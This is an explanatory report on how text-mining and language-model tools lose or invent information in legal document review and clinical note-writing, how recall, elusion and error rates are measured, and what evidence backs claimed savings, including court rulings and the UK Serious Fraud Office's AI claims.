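# Text-mining AI in legal and health-care work: reliability, accountability and the evidence for its claimed benefits

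## How text-mining systems work and how their errors are measured

Text mining is the use of software to search, sort or summarise documents written in ordinary language, such as emails, judgments, patient notes and research papers, or to extract information from them. Lawyers were already searching evidence by computer in the 1980s. Prosecutors, immigration officials, doctors and medical researchers now use text-mining systems too. Many newer systems rely on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to an instruction.

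People use text-mining systems mainly because there is too much text to read. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or nearly 600 per stay. Doctors on a busy ward don't reread all of that, and law firms don't read every email in a large company. But a missed email can make a trial unfair to the defendant, and an allergy missing from a patient's summary can lead to the wrong drug. So it matters how these systems lose or invent information, how often they do it, and whether the people using them notice.

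### From file to output

A text-mining system begins by unpacking files. An email may contain a zipped folder, which holds a spreadsheet, which holds a scanned invoice, and the software has to open every layer to reach the invoice. Password-protected, damaged or unusual files may fail to open, sometimes without warning. Lost files have caused serious trouble for the UK Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery.

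The software then turns each file into plain text. Scans and photographs need optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the image of a page into characters. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even when every character is right. In its example, a contract had "ninety (90)" days struck out and replaced with sixty, and a daily penalty of $5,000 struck out and replaced with $2,000. OCR kept all the words but dropped the lines through them. The language model therefore received a clause with both sets of figures, and its answer attributed the contradiction to drafting errors. On documents where such styling carries meaning, ten extraction tools averaged 82.9% accuracy, but answers based on their text were right only about 53% of the time.

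Later steps can correct some extraction errors. On watermarked pages, the answers were more accurate than the extracted text (90.2% against 80.5%) because the model could guess obscured words from the words around them. Lost structure is harder to repair. Changing the search method or how documents were split barely narrowed the gap caused by poor extraction.

The system then builds an index, which lists the words in the collection and the documents where each occurs, so that a search does not have to reread everything. An index that leaves out very common words to save space may leave out "no" and "not", so a search for "no evidence of cancer" cannot separate clear scans from worrying ones. Systems built around language models usually cut documents into passages and index those. A cut in the wrong place can put a drug and its dose in one passage and the doctor's decision to stop the drug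 in the next.

Searching or classifying then separates the documents that go on to the next step from the rest of the collection. Usually nobody looks at the rest again, except perhaps at a sample.

Some systems then extract particular facts, such as a contract's end date or a patient's medicines. This step can easily lose context, so that "mother had breast cancer" is recorded as the daughter's diagnosis. Extraction also doesn't always improve the steps that follow. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, write notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. When the model listed the facts first and wrote the note from the list, it made 25 serious fabrications and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 when it wrote the note directly.

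A system that writes summaries or answers can also add information that has no source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, whose company evaluates AI systems, reports on three commercial products that write notes of medical consultations. Two of them recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

Finally, a person checks the output, at least in principle. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice software in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the checker normally sees the output, perhaps with some of its sources, and seldom sees the files that failed to open or the documents that the search did not retrieve.

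Early losses are hard to detect because each step works only on what the previous step passed along, and a test of a late step uses the same material. A reviewer who judges every document correctly still has no way of knowing about an attachment that never reached the index. The losses also compound. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) works through a case in which a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, a trained classifier picks out 70% of those, and human reviewers recognise 70% of what reaches them. Together, the three steps identify only 34% of the relevant documents. At 85% per step, the result is 61%.

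### Keyword search, classifiers and language models

Keyword search returns the documents that contain chosen words. For example, a lawyer in a bribery case might search a company's emails for "commission" and "consultant". The method is simple and anyone can inspect it, but the people who wrote the emails may not have used the words the searcher chooses. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. For each of 51 requests, they searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant material. On average they had found 20%. Of the material they found, 79% was relevant, which may well have contributed to their overestimate.

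A trained classifier learns from examples. In a lawsuit, reviewers label some emails as relevant or irrelevant, and the software ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, or predictive coding. One common method, logistic regression, gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a document and converts the total into a probability. Grossman and Cormack favour continuous active learning, in which reviewers read the top-ranked documents, the software retrains the classifier on their decisions, and the cycle repeats until hardly any of the top-ranked documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack own the trademark on that name and a patent on a related method. A classifier can find a relevant email that lacks an expected keyword, such as "commission", if it resembles emails the reviewers marked relevant, but it may rank a relevant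 document very low if nobody has labelled anything like it.

Large language models write new text. For example, a hospital doctor can ask one to condense a week of ward notes into a discharge summary. The model writes the summary piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the instruction, the notes and the text so far. These continuations are often true, but the basic procedure has no separate step for checking finished sentences against the notes, and false sentences read as fluently as true ones.

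Retrieval-augmented generation searches for relevant documents before the model answers. A legal research assistant, for example, might fetch ten judgments on unfair dismissal and have the model answer from them. Users can check the answer against these sources, but the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread a passage that the search found. Sun and colleagues could distinguish these failures by comparing results from one text-extraction tool with results from a perfect transcription. On extremely long or wide pages, retrieval of evidence and accuracy of answers were both a little over 20 points lower with the tool. On text with meaningful styling, retrieval was about 11 points lower and accuracy about 41 points lower, because the search often found the right clause without the styling that gave it its meaning.

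### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system finds. Precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Elusion, which is easy to misunderstand, is the share of the documents it sets aside that are relevant. In the introduction to *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (2013), Grossman and Cormack complained that statistical terms had reached legal practice amid "widespread misunderstanding".

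Take a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. The system selects 60,000, and 8,000 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Set aside | 2,000 | 938,000 | 940,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision = 8,000 ÷ 60,000 = 13.3%

Recall = 8,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80%

Elusion = 2,000 ÷ 940,000 = about 0.2%

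A supplier could truthfully report that 99.8% of the documents set aside were irrelevant, even though they included a fifth of all the relevant material. Elusion, the share of set-aside documents that are relevant, is low here mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with. A system that selected nothing would have an elusion rate of only 1%, but its recall would be zero.

Low precision means that reviewers spend time reading irrelevant documents, 52,000 of them in this case. Missing evidence because of low recall is a more serious problem in disclosure, the legal duty to give the other side relevant documents, including those that help its case.

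These measures also leave out documents that were never indexed. If another 1,000 relevant documents were in attachments that the software failed to open, measured recall would stay at 80%, but true recall would be 8,000 out of 11,000, or 73%.

Nobody knows the number of relevant documents in advance. Teams estimate it by having people label a random sample, and showing that an error rate is very low takes a large sample. People also disagree about relevance. According to Grossman and Cormack, a second competent team will agree with no more than about 70% of the "relevant" labels assigned by the first. A good review can therefore have a measured recall of 70%, and a claim of 99% should raise the question of who decided what was relevant.

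### Hallucinations, omissions and the people who check

Errors in generated text occur in individual statements. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support, such as an invented case or symptom. An omission is a fact that matters to the task and appears in the source but not in the output.

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check 450 notes for hallucinations and omissions by comparing every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcript sentences. They rated 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to cause harm.

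That is correct per error, but the transcripts were much longer than the notes, and there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). The omission rate of 3.45% amounts to nearly four missing sentences per note. Most of the study's authors work for Tortus AI, a vendor of note-writing software. They tested only GPT-4, so their rates are a poor guide to current products. Omission rates in other studies also depend on the denominator. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, quote published rates from 3–4% to 47%, where the low figure is per sentence and the high one is the share of summaries with at least one omission.

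Omissions are harder to notice than invented statements. A checker can catch an invented statement by looking for support in the source and finding none, but for missing facts, as Lin and colleagues explain, there is no fixed set of claims to verify. The checker has to reread the source, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary includes each one. Omissions may also be more common. In one evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 AI summaries of patient records.

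Software that checks other software is much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. Fox and colleagues took pairs of notes, one complete and one with a planted error, and measured how often an AI checker gave the flawed note the lower score. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

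The evidence on human checkers is thinner and mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with little difference between omissions and other mistakes. In a preliminary test by Bedi and colleagues, with 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source beside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions, and 60.3% when software highlighted likely gaps. So nobody has shown that careful checkers miss omissions more often than inventions. But they have almost no chance of finding an omission unless they reread the source, which is the work the summary is supposed to spare them.

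Checkers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and reading an image differs from reading a summary, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

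Automation bias can also mean failing to act because the system gave no prompt, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes from following wrong advice. For example, a doctor might not ask about allergies because a summary lists none. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, which is a concern for summaries of very long records.

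### Net time saved

Checking takes time, and many claims of efficiency leave it out. The saving that matters is:

Net time saved = old time − (tool time + checking time + correction time)

Suppose a task used to take 60 minutes. The tool takes 5 minutes, and a person spends 25 checking the result and finds nothing to correct. The saving is 30 minutes, or 50%. Counting only the tool's 5 minutes would give a saving of 92%. If corrections took another 10 minutes, the saving would drop to 33%.

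These terms are rarely measured. *For the record* found few measurements for AI-drafted medical notes. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, and in a separate comparison, the software took about a minute to produce a draft for a 15-minute consultation. Clinicians' impressions are a weak substitute for measurements. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

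Under this formula, a user can also increase the time saved by checking less. A time figure therefore means little without an error rate for the same work after the same amount of checking.

### Ranking the evidence of benefit

Vendor figures are the weakest evidence, because the vendor chooses the documents, the test and the definition of an error. Grossman and Cormack recount that after two methods of technology-assisted review did well in studies, other suppliers relabelled their existing search products and cited the same studies as proof. Even when a vendor publishes its results openly, their meaning can be unclear. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the vendor reported that clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

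Concordance, or how often a system's recommendation matches that of human specialists, is a somewhat better measure. But specialists disagree among themselves, and where they share a mistaken habit, a system that reproduces it will score well.

An accuracy test on past documents compares the system's output with an independently established answer. It can reveal errors that concordance would miss, though the result still depends on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues report that changing the reviewers' instructions raised the share of AI-written notes with a reportable problem from 27.8% to 96.5%. Such tests also usually measure the software alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 performed well by itself on written cases, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly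 better than doctors with their usual resources.

Before-and-after comparisons study real users doing real work, but staffing, caseload or other conditions may change at the same time, and the first people to adopt a tool are often the keenest. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use the tool or not, so that researchers can attribute a difference to the tool. The setting still matters, and most of the randomised evidence on language models as diagnostic aids comes from written cases rather than live consultations.

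Outcomes for litigants or patients rank highest, such as whether a defendant received the document that helped the defence or whether a patient got the right treatment. Measuring them still requires a fair comparison, ideally in a randomised trial. Such trials are hard to run because serious harm is rare enough to require a great many cases, and because a court may never learn of a document that nobody found.

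## Predictive coding in civil litigation

In civil lawsuits in the United States and England, lawyers once met the duty of disclosure (called discovery in the United States) by reading paper files. Email made that very expensive. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite an antitrust case in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages. According to Bloomberg Law's *Under Fire*, document review can account for 50 to 90% of the cost of discovery. Litigants turned to software mainly to reduce how much lawyers had to read.

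### What keyword searches missed

Lawyers used keyword search before predictive coding. In the best-known test of keyword search, lawyers found 20% of the relevant documents on average while believing they had found at least 75%. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes the test, which used IBM's search program STAIRS and just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers needed for its defence in a real lawsuit over a train accident. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned the two lead lawyers' requests into searches. The lawyers graded the results and asked for more searching where they wanted it. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

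Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of everything would have contained too few relevant documents to be useful. They sampled instead from parts of the database they expected to be rich in relevant material, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests Blair and Maron measured, recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because more relevant documents may have been outside the sampled parts.

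The main cause was that people used different words for the same thing. Critics of the accident at issue called it an "accident", while those who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One device had five different names, and the researchers spent a 40-hour week tracing such alternative names before they ran out of time. Narrowing a search by requiring more words made it miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word and a 50% chance of thinking of another, and that these words appear in 70% and 60% of the relevant documents. A search that requires both words then has a 12.6% chance of finding a given relevant document (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6).

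Salton (1986) replied by suggesting ways to broaden a search, such as adding synonyms and related terms. But STAIRS already had a thesaurus tool, and Blair and Maron thought it unfair to blame users for failing to guess the right combination of words. The 20% figure comes from one lawsuit and one program, so it is not an estimate for keyword search in general. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, because they knew the case well and could search for as long as they liked.

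### How a technology-assisted review works

In a technology-assisted review, the team first chooses which documents to include, often with a keyword search. The classifier does not process any documents that the search leaves out.

Lawyers then train the software. In the older workflow, TAR 1.0, they label a seed set of documents, chosen at random or by searching, and correct the software's predictions over several rounds until further corrections make little difference. The software then scores the whole collection, and the team chooses a cut-off score. In TAR 2.0, or continuous active learning, reviewers label the top-ranked documents throughout, so by the end a person has read nearly every document that the other side will receive.

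Teams usually stop a continuous review when relevant documents become scarce. If the first batch of 1,000 contained 700 relevant documents and the latest contains 10, reviewers are now reading 100 documents to find one. Whether to continue depends on what is at stake in the case, and no formula can decide that. Relevant documents may also seem scarcer than they are, because the classifier may have already found those similar to the ones it has seen while different ones remain far down the ranking.

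For that reason, teams check a random sample of the discarded documents. In a continuous review, this elusion test can greatly overstate recall because it doesn't detect errors in the reviewers' own labels. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, imagines a collection of 5 million documents. Reviewers label 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. From a sample, they estimate that the unread pile holds 80,000 relevant documents, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But if 25,000 of their "relevant" documents are irrelevant and 300,000 of their "irrelevant" ones are relevant, true recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

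Forrest chose severe error rates, but the problem also occurs in practice. His article cites a 2024 study in which Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues examined a real review of 169,000 documents. In five comparisons, the elusion method gave recall figures 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a method that also sampled the reviewers' decisions.

### How sample size limits a recall estimate

Only relevant documents count towards recall, so the precision of a recall estimate depends on how many of them the sample contains. For a simple random sample of the whole collection, the usual approximation is:

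Margin of error (95% confidence) ≈ 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ relevant documents in the sample)

For a review with a true recall of 80%, this gives:

| Documents sampled | Margin if 1% are relevant | Margin if 10% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±25 points | ±8 points |
| 2,400 | ±16 points | ±5 points |
| 10,000 | ±8 points | ±2.5 points |

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test in which an expert labelled 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant. One review had identified 47 of the 73, giving an estimated recall of 64.4%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 52.3% to 75.3%.

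Lawyers often quote a much narrower margin, such as "95% confidence, plus or minus 2%". A sample of about 2,400 documents gives that margin for a share of everything sampled, such as elusion, but may leave recall uncertain by 16 points, as the table shows. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case described by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a 2-point margin and OpenAI proposed 95% with a 5-point margin. Those standards require samples of roughly 3,400 and 385 documents, but neither sample size guarantees the proposed margin for recall.

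### The 2011 comparison with human reviewers

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) did more than any other study to promote technology-assisted review. It used data from the TREC Legal Track, a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which teams searched the same collection for the same requests. The data came from five reviews in the 2009 round, four by the University of Waterloo and one by the company H5. The collection for that round was 569,034 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

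Grossman and Cormack compared software-assisted review with manual review using the labels that TREC's human assessors had given to samples of the documents. From these labels, they estimated how well the assessors would have done if they had read the whole collection. They scored both kinds of review against the final version of the same labels, after the teams had challenged some of them and a senior lawyer had ruled on the challenges. The software-assisted reviews averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for manual review. The result for precision is stronger than the result for recall, because the human assessors had higher recall on two of the five requests.

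Grossman and Cormack chose two teams that did well, so the study compares some of the best software-assisted reviews with ordinary manual ones. The results support the title's claim that software-assisted review "can be" better, but they are little evidence of how a typical product performs. One of the teams was Cormack's own. The other, H5, relied on rules written by experts rather than on a trained classifier.

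The answer key also favoured the teams, because they could consult the senior lawyer about what counted as relevant and so had a better chance of matching that lawyer's views. Labels that nobody challenged stayed in the key even if they were wrong. However, Grossman and Cormack found that most of the human misses were plain mistakes. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, only 4% involved documents whose relevance was open to argument. Reasonable disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain the human reviewers' misses, but the teams still had an advantage.

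Some judges read the study more broadly. A list kept by Grossman and Cormack includes *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), in which a federal magistrate judge in Nevada cited the study as showing that predictive coding was "far more accurate" than human review or keyword searches.

### Acceptance by the courts

A court first approved predictive coding in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case in New York with about 3 million emails to search. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote that computer-assisted review "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases" (quoted in Winston & Strawn, *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, 2026). The parties had agreed to use predictive coding but disagreed about how. Peck approved the defendants' general method but refused to let them limit review in advance to the 40,000 top-ranked documents, because nobody yet knew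 how far down the ranking relevant documents would appear.

In England, the High Court approved the use of predictive coding in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*. The parties had more than 17 million files, or about 3.1 million without duplicates, and had agreed to use the method. Master Matthews, the judge handling the case's procedure, found nothing in the court rules against it and no evidence that it was less accurate than manual review. He also noted that reading everything by hand would cost far more. A few months later, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the High Court ordered predictive coding even though one party objected.

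In both *Da Silva Moore* and *Pyrrho*, the court judged whether a review plan was reasonable before anyone had measured its results. Neither decision settles how the opposing party can find out whether the review worked.

### What the other side may inspect

A party that receives documents cannot see those that the review left out, so it may ask for the training documents, the stopping point and the validation results. The party doing the review usually answers that its lawyers' choices are confidential, that its opponent has no right to see irrelevant documents, and that arguments about method add to the cost the software was meant to reduce.

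The defendants in *Da Silva Moore* had offered to show the plaintiffs their training documents, including irrelevant ones, and Peck encouraged such openness. In 2013, however, the judge in the *Biomet* hip implant litigation held that the rules did not allow the court to make the company identify its seed set. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015, Peck described the decisions on this issue as split.

Courts have been more willing to intervene over validation. The ACEDS article quotes an April 2025 order in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, in which a magistrate judge rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the discarded documents and ordered samples from the full set, including documents that reviewers had already labelled.

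In 2026 the dispute extended to language models in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn was reviewing 204,444 documents with Relativity aiR, which uses a language model to decide whether each document is relevant, and people checked only samples. The plaintiffs did not object to that, but they wanted elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human checkers. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) explains that the court treated the product as a form of technology-assisted review and refused the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production. The court also let LinkedIn use 25 keyword searches to reduce the collection before the review.

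That standard is hard to meet. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The opposing party has to find gaps by other means, such as noticing that a reply refers to an email missing from the production.

A week later, another judge in the same California district approved a much more open arrangement that both sides had agreed to in *James v. Cerebras*. Under the terms listed in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties must disclose every prompt (the written instructions to the model) and report changes within three business days. They must also sample the documents the model rejects, and they expect elusion to stay at or below 3%. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate*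 (2026) attributes the contrast largely to the parties' agreements. The 2023 agreement in *Schulte* required only that a party disclose its use of technology-assisted review.

A review can meet the 3% ceiling on elusion and still miss more than a third of the relevant documents. In the 1,000-document sample described above, the review with 64.4% recall selected about 120 documents and left 26 relevant ones among the other 880, an elusion of 2.95%.

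Expert witnesses may face stricter rules on using AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose documents for her to read, and nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. A federal judge held that the prompts formed part of the basis for her opinions.

### Language models as reviewers

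Lawyers train a predictive coding model by marking example documents as relevant or not. With a product such as aiR, they instead describe what is relevant in ordinary language, and the model rates each document and gives reasons and quotations.

The sample of 1,000 came from the most detailed public comparison so far, which the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. The comparison used 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one review, a lawyer wrote prompts and aiR labelled the documents. In the other, 24 people worked with continuous active learning. Measured against one expert's labels, aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, and the human team had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

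Cormack and Grossman object that the two reviews were not comparable. The human team's total included only documents that the software had ranked highly and a contract reviewer had then accepted, whereas nobody filtered aiR's selections. With the same human filter applied to both, aiR's recall falls to 59.5%, below the other review's 64%. With no filter on either, aiR's recall is 88% and the active-learning software's is 97.2%, though the software reached that figure by selecting most of the collection. They also report that their own older method, trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels, roughly matched aiR.

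They have an interest in defending methods they developed, but their figures show that the problem lay with the contract reviewers, who had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. The test is therefore poor evidence that language models rank documents better than older classifiers, but better evidence that, at least in this case, a language model can replace a first round of human reading without losing more relevant documents than the humans did.

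Even the expert's labels were uncertain. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the researchers showed the expert aiR's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. The expert then changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. He may have corrected mistakes, or the fluent explanations may have swayed him. Nobody tested whether the explanations could also lead him to change correct labels.

Other results rest on weaker baselines. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues found 89% recall and 85% precision for aiR on 1,600 documents from an earlier case, measured against the original human coding, which may itself have been wrong. Results were more mixed when the model sorted documents by legal issue. In a press release on Business Wire, the supplier Syllo reported an average estimated recall of 97.8% over its last ten completed reviews.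 ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports that another supplier, DecoverAI, tested nine models and found that the most expensive came next to last. The test used only 100 documents, so small differences between the models mean little.

Random sampling of the whole collection works as well for language models as for classifiers, because it tests the labels regardless of how the software produced them. It would also have revealed the failure in Redgrave's human review, whose elusion test had indicated 100% recall. That test found no relevant documents in the unread pile, but it could not detect those that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

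Language models require some extra care. Lawyers who adjust a prompt until it performs well on a sample need a fresh sample to test it, and the people who label that sample shouldn't see the model's reasons first. The stopping rules are also harder to apply to language models. A team with a ranked list can read further down if recall is too low, but Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs in aiR's ratings and no principled way to choose between them. Recall and precision apply only to yes-or-no labels. As Cameron points out, the same products also write summaries and chronologies, which these tests do not cover.

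English judges have so far considered language models mainly as an aid to human reviewers. In December 2025, in *Gormsen v Meta*, the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, relying on a law firm's account, reports that the tribunal doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

### Fewer documents read and lower total cost

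The reduction in reading is well supported. In the five software-assisted reviews of the 2011 study, people read on average 1.9% of the documents, which Grossman and Cormack called a "fifty-fold savings". But litigants must still pay to collect and store the files, set up and test the software, and check for privileged documents, such as legal advice, that the other side must not see. If review makes up half the cost of discovery, cutting review costs by 98% lowers the total by 49% at most, before counting the price of the software.

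Those other costs can be large. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, cite two cases in which storing the documents alone cost $340,498 and about $430,000. They also cite *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, in which a review that used predictive coding cost $791,700 for 322,524 documents, or about $2.45 each. Lawyers still spent more than 3,600 hours reading documents in that review.

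The most striking claim about speed comes from the Redgrave test, in which the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, 98% less than the 1,123 hours of the human review. But aiR had low precision, and about 7,000 of the roughly 10,000 documents it selected were irrelevant by the expert's standard. A party that wanted people to read the selected documents before handing them over would need another 250 to 330 hours at the human team's pace. That would cut the time saving to between 69% and 76%, and recall would fall to the lower level of the human review.

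Saving hours also does not necessarily save money. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity about the limits of a subscription and the charges for exceeding them, the company declined to give figures. In a summer 2026 eDiscovery pricing survey (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both services put language-model review in a lower price band per document than review by lawyers. The total bill can still rise if the lower price leads parties to review more documents. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for more documents to be reviewed, and the judge refused partly because running aiR on several terabytes of files would have added substantial processing, storage and human review costs.

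## Evidence disclosure at the UK Serious Fraud Office

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes the most serious fraud and bribery cases. In criminal cases in England and Wales, the prosecution does most of the searching for documents, whereas in civil cases each side searches its own files and hands over what it finds. A document the prosecution misses might have kept the defendant out of prison. In 2018 the SFO announced that AI would make its document reviews faster and more accurate. In 2023 and 2026 it abandoned two major prosecutions, partly because documents had been missing from its searches on an older system.

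The duty of disclosure comes from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which Parliament passed after repeated disclosure failures contributed to miscarriages of justice. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution's case or help the defendant's, even if they do not plan to use it at trial. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) describes the process. Investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. A disclosure officer then lists the relevant but unused material in schedules and identifies items that may meet the legal test, and a prosecutor decides which of them the defence should receive.

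HMCPSI's *Serious Fraud Office* (2024), a report by the official inspectorate for prosecutors, gives the SFO's rough estimate that disclosure uses 25% of its operational budget and 40% of its staff capacity. According to the journalist Maria Shahid, the average SFO case grew from about 2 million documents to 6 million between 2010 and 2017, and the largest live case in January 2025 had about 48 million. At one document a minute, 400 people would need about a year to read those 48 million. The Attorney General's guidelines therefore allow prosecutors to look for relevant material with suitable search terms, so they may hold relevant documents without knowing it.

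### The 2018 claims for AI review

The SFO first used AI in its investigation of the engineering company Rolls-Royce, which had supplied about 30 million documents. The software searched for documents that might be privileged, such as legal advice. Investigators are not allowed to read these, so the SFO had previously paid independent barristers to go through the files first.

The Serious Fraud Office's 2018 press release *AI powered ‘Robo-Lawyer’ helps step up the SFO’s fight against economic crime* claimed that the technology could process more than half a million documents a day, had worked 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer, and had achieved a lower error rate than human lawyers alone.

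The two claims about speed are plausible. Together they imply that a lawyer reviews about 250 documents in an eight-hour day, or 31 an hour, which is close to the pace of the human reviewers in the Redgrave test. At half a million documents a day, the software would have needed 60 days for the whole Rolls-Royce collection. But the SFO published no timings with the claims, and the figures cover only the software's speed, not the hours people spent setting it up and checking the documents it flagged.

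The SFO published even less to support the claim about errors. It gave no error rate for the software or for the barristers, and did not explain what counted as an error. A privilege review can produce two kinds of error. If the software misses a privileged document, investigators may read something the law forbids them to see. If it flags an ordinary document, they may have to wait for evidence they are entitled to use. Software can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other, so a claim about "error rate" means little without both figures.

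Even a very good result in the pilot would have revealed little about disclosure. A lawyer's name or a law firm's email address strongly suggests that a document may be privileged, but there is no comparable clue that a document would help the defence. The SFO's announcement said that its new review system, OpenText's Axcelerate, would only "eventually" be able to sort documents by relevance. The SFO planned to run Axcelerate alongside the pilot tool, the "robot" from the Rolls-Royce case, but coverage such as Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers* treated the two as one, which made the pilot's figures seem to apply to Axcelerate as well. OpenText's customer story, *Serious Fraud Office*, lists results including a simpler review process and more efficient investigators, but gives no figures.

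The SFO's technology chief also predicted "significantly lower cost", again without a figure. In a 2025 reply to a freedom-of-information request, the SFO disclosed that it had paid £3.35 million for Axcelerate. It also pays £396,000 a year for the licence and maintenance, and £60,000 to £90,000 a month for training and support, so the running costs total between £1.1 million and £1.5 million a year. Axcelerate may still save money if it replaces enough hours of barristers' time, but checking this would also require figures for the hours saved and what they would have cost.

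The SFO has continued to have trouble handling privileged material. In 2024 the inspectorate found that its procedures for keeping this material from investigators were sound but that staff shortages caused delays. HMCPSI's *SFO Disclosure follow up inspection scope* (2026) includes its earlier recommendation that the SFO review how it manages the material. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials*, an oversight body found that the SFO had no reliable system for tracking privileged communications and relied on outside lawyers to identify them. It called this a "significant risk" to the SFO's cases. The tracking problem doesn't prove that the 2018 software worked badly, since tracking documents is a different task from detecting them. But the SFO still depended on outside lawyers to identify privileged material, the task it had used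 to promote its AI eight years earlier.

### Words next to a full stop

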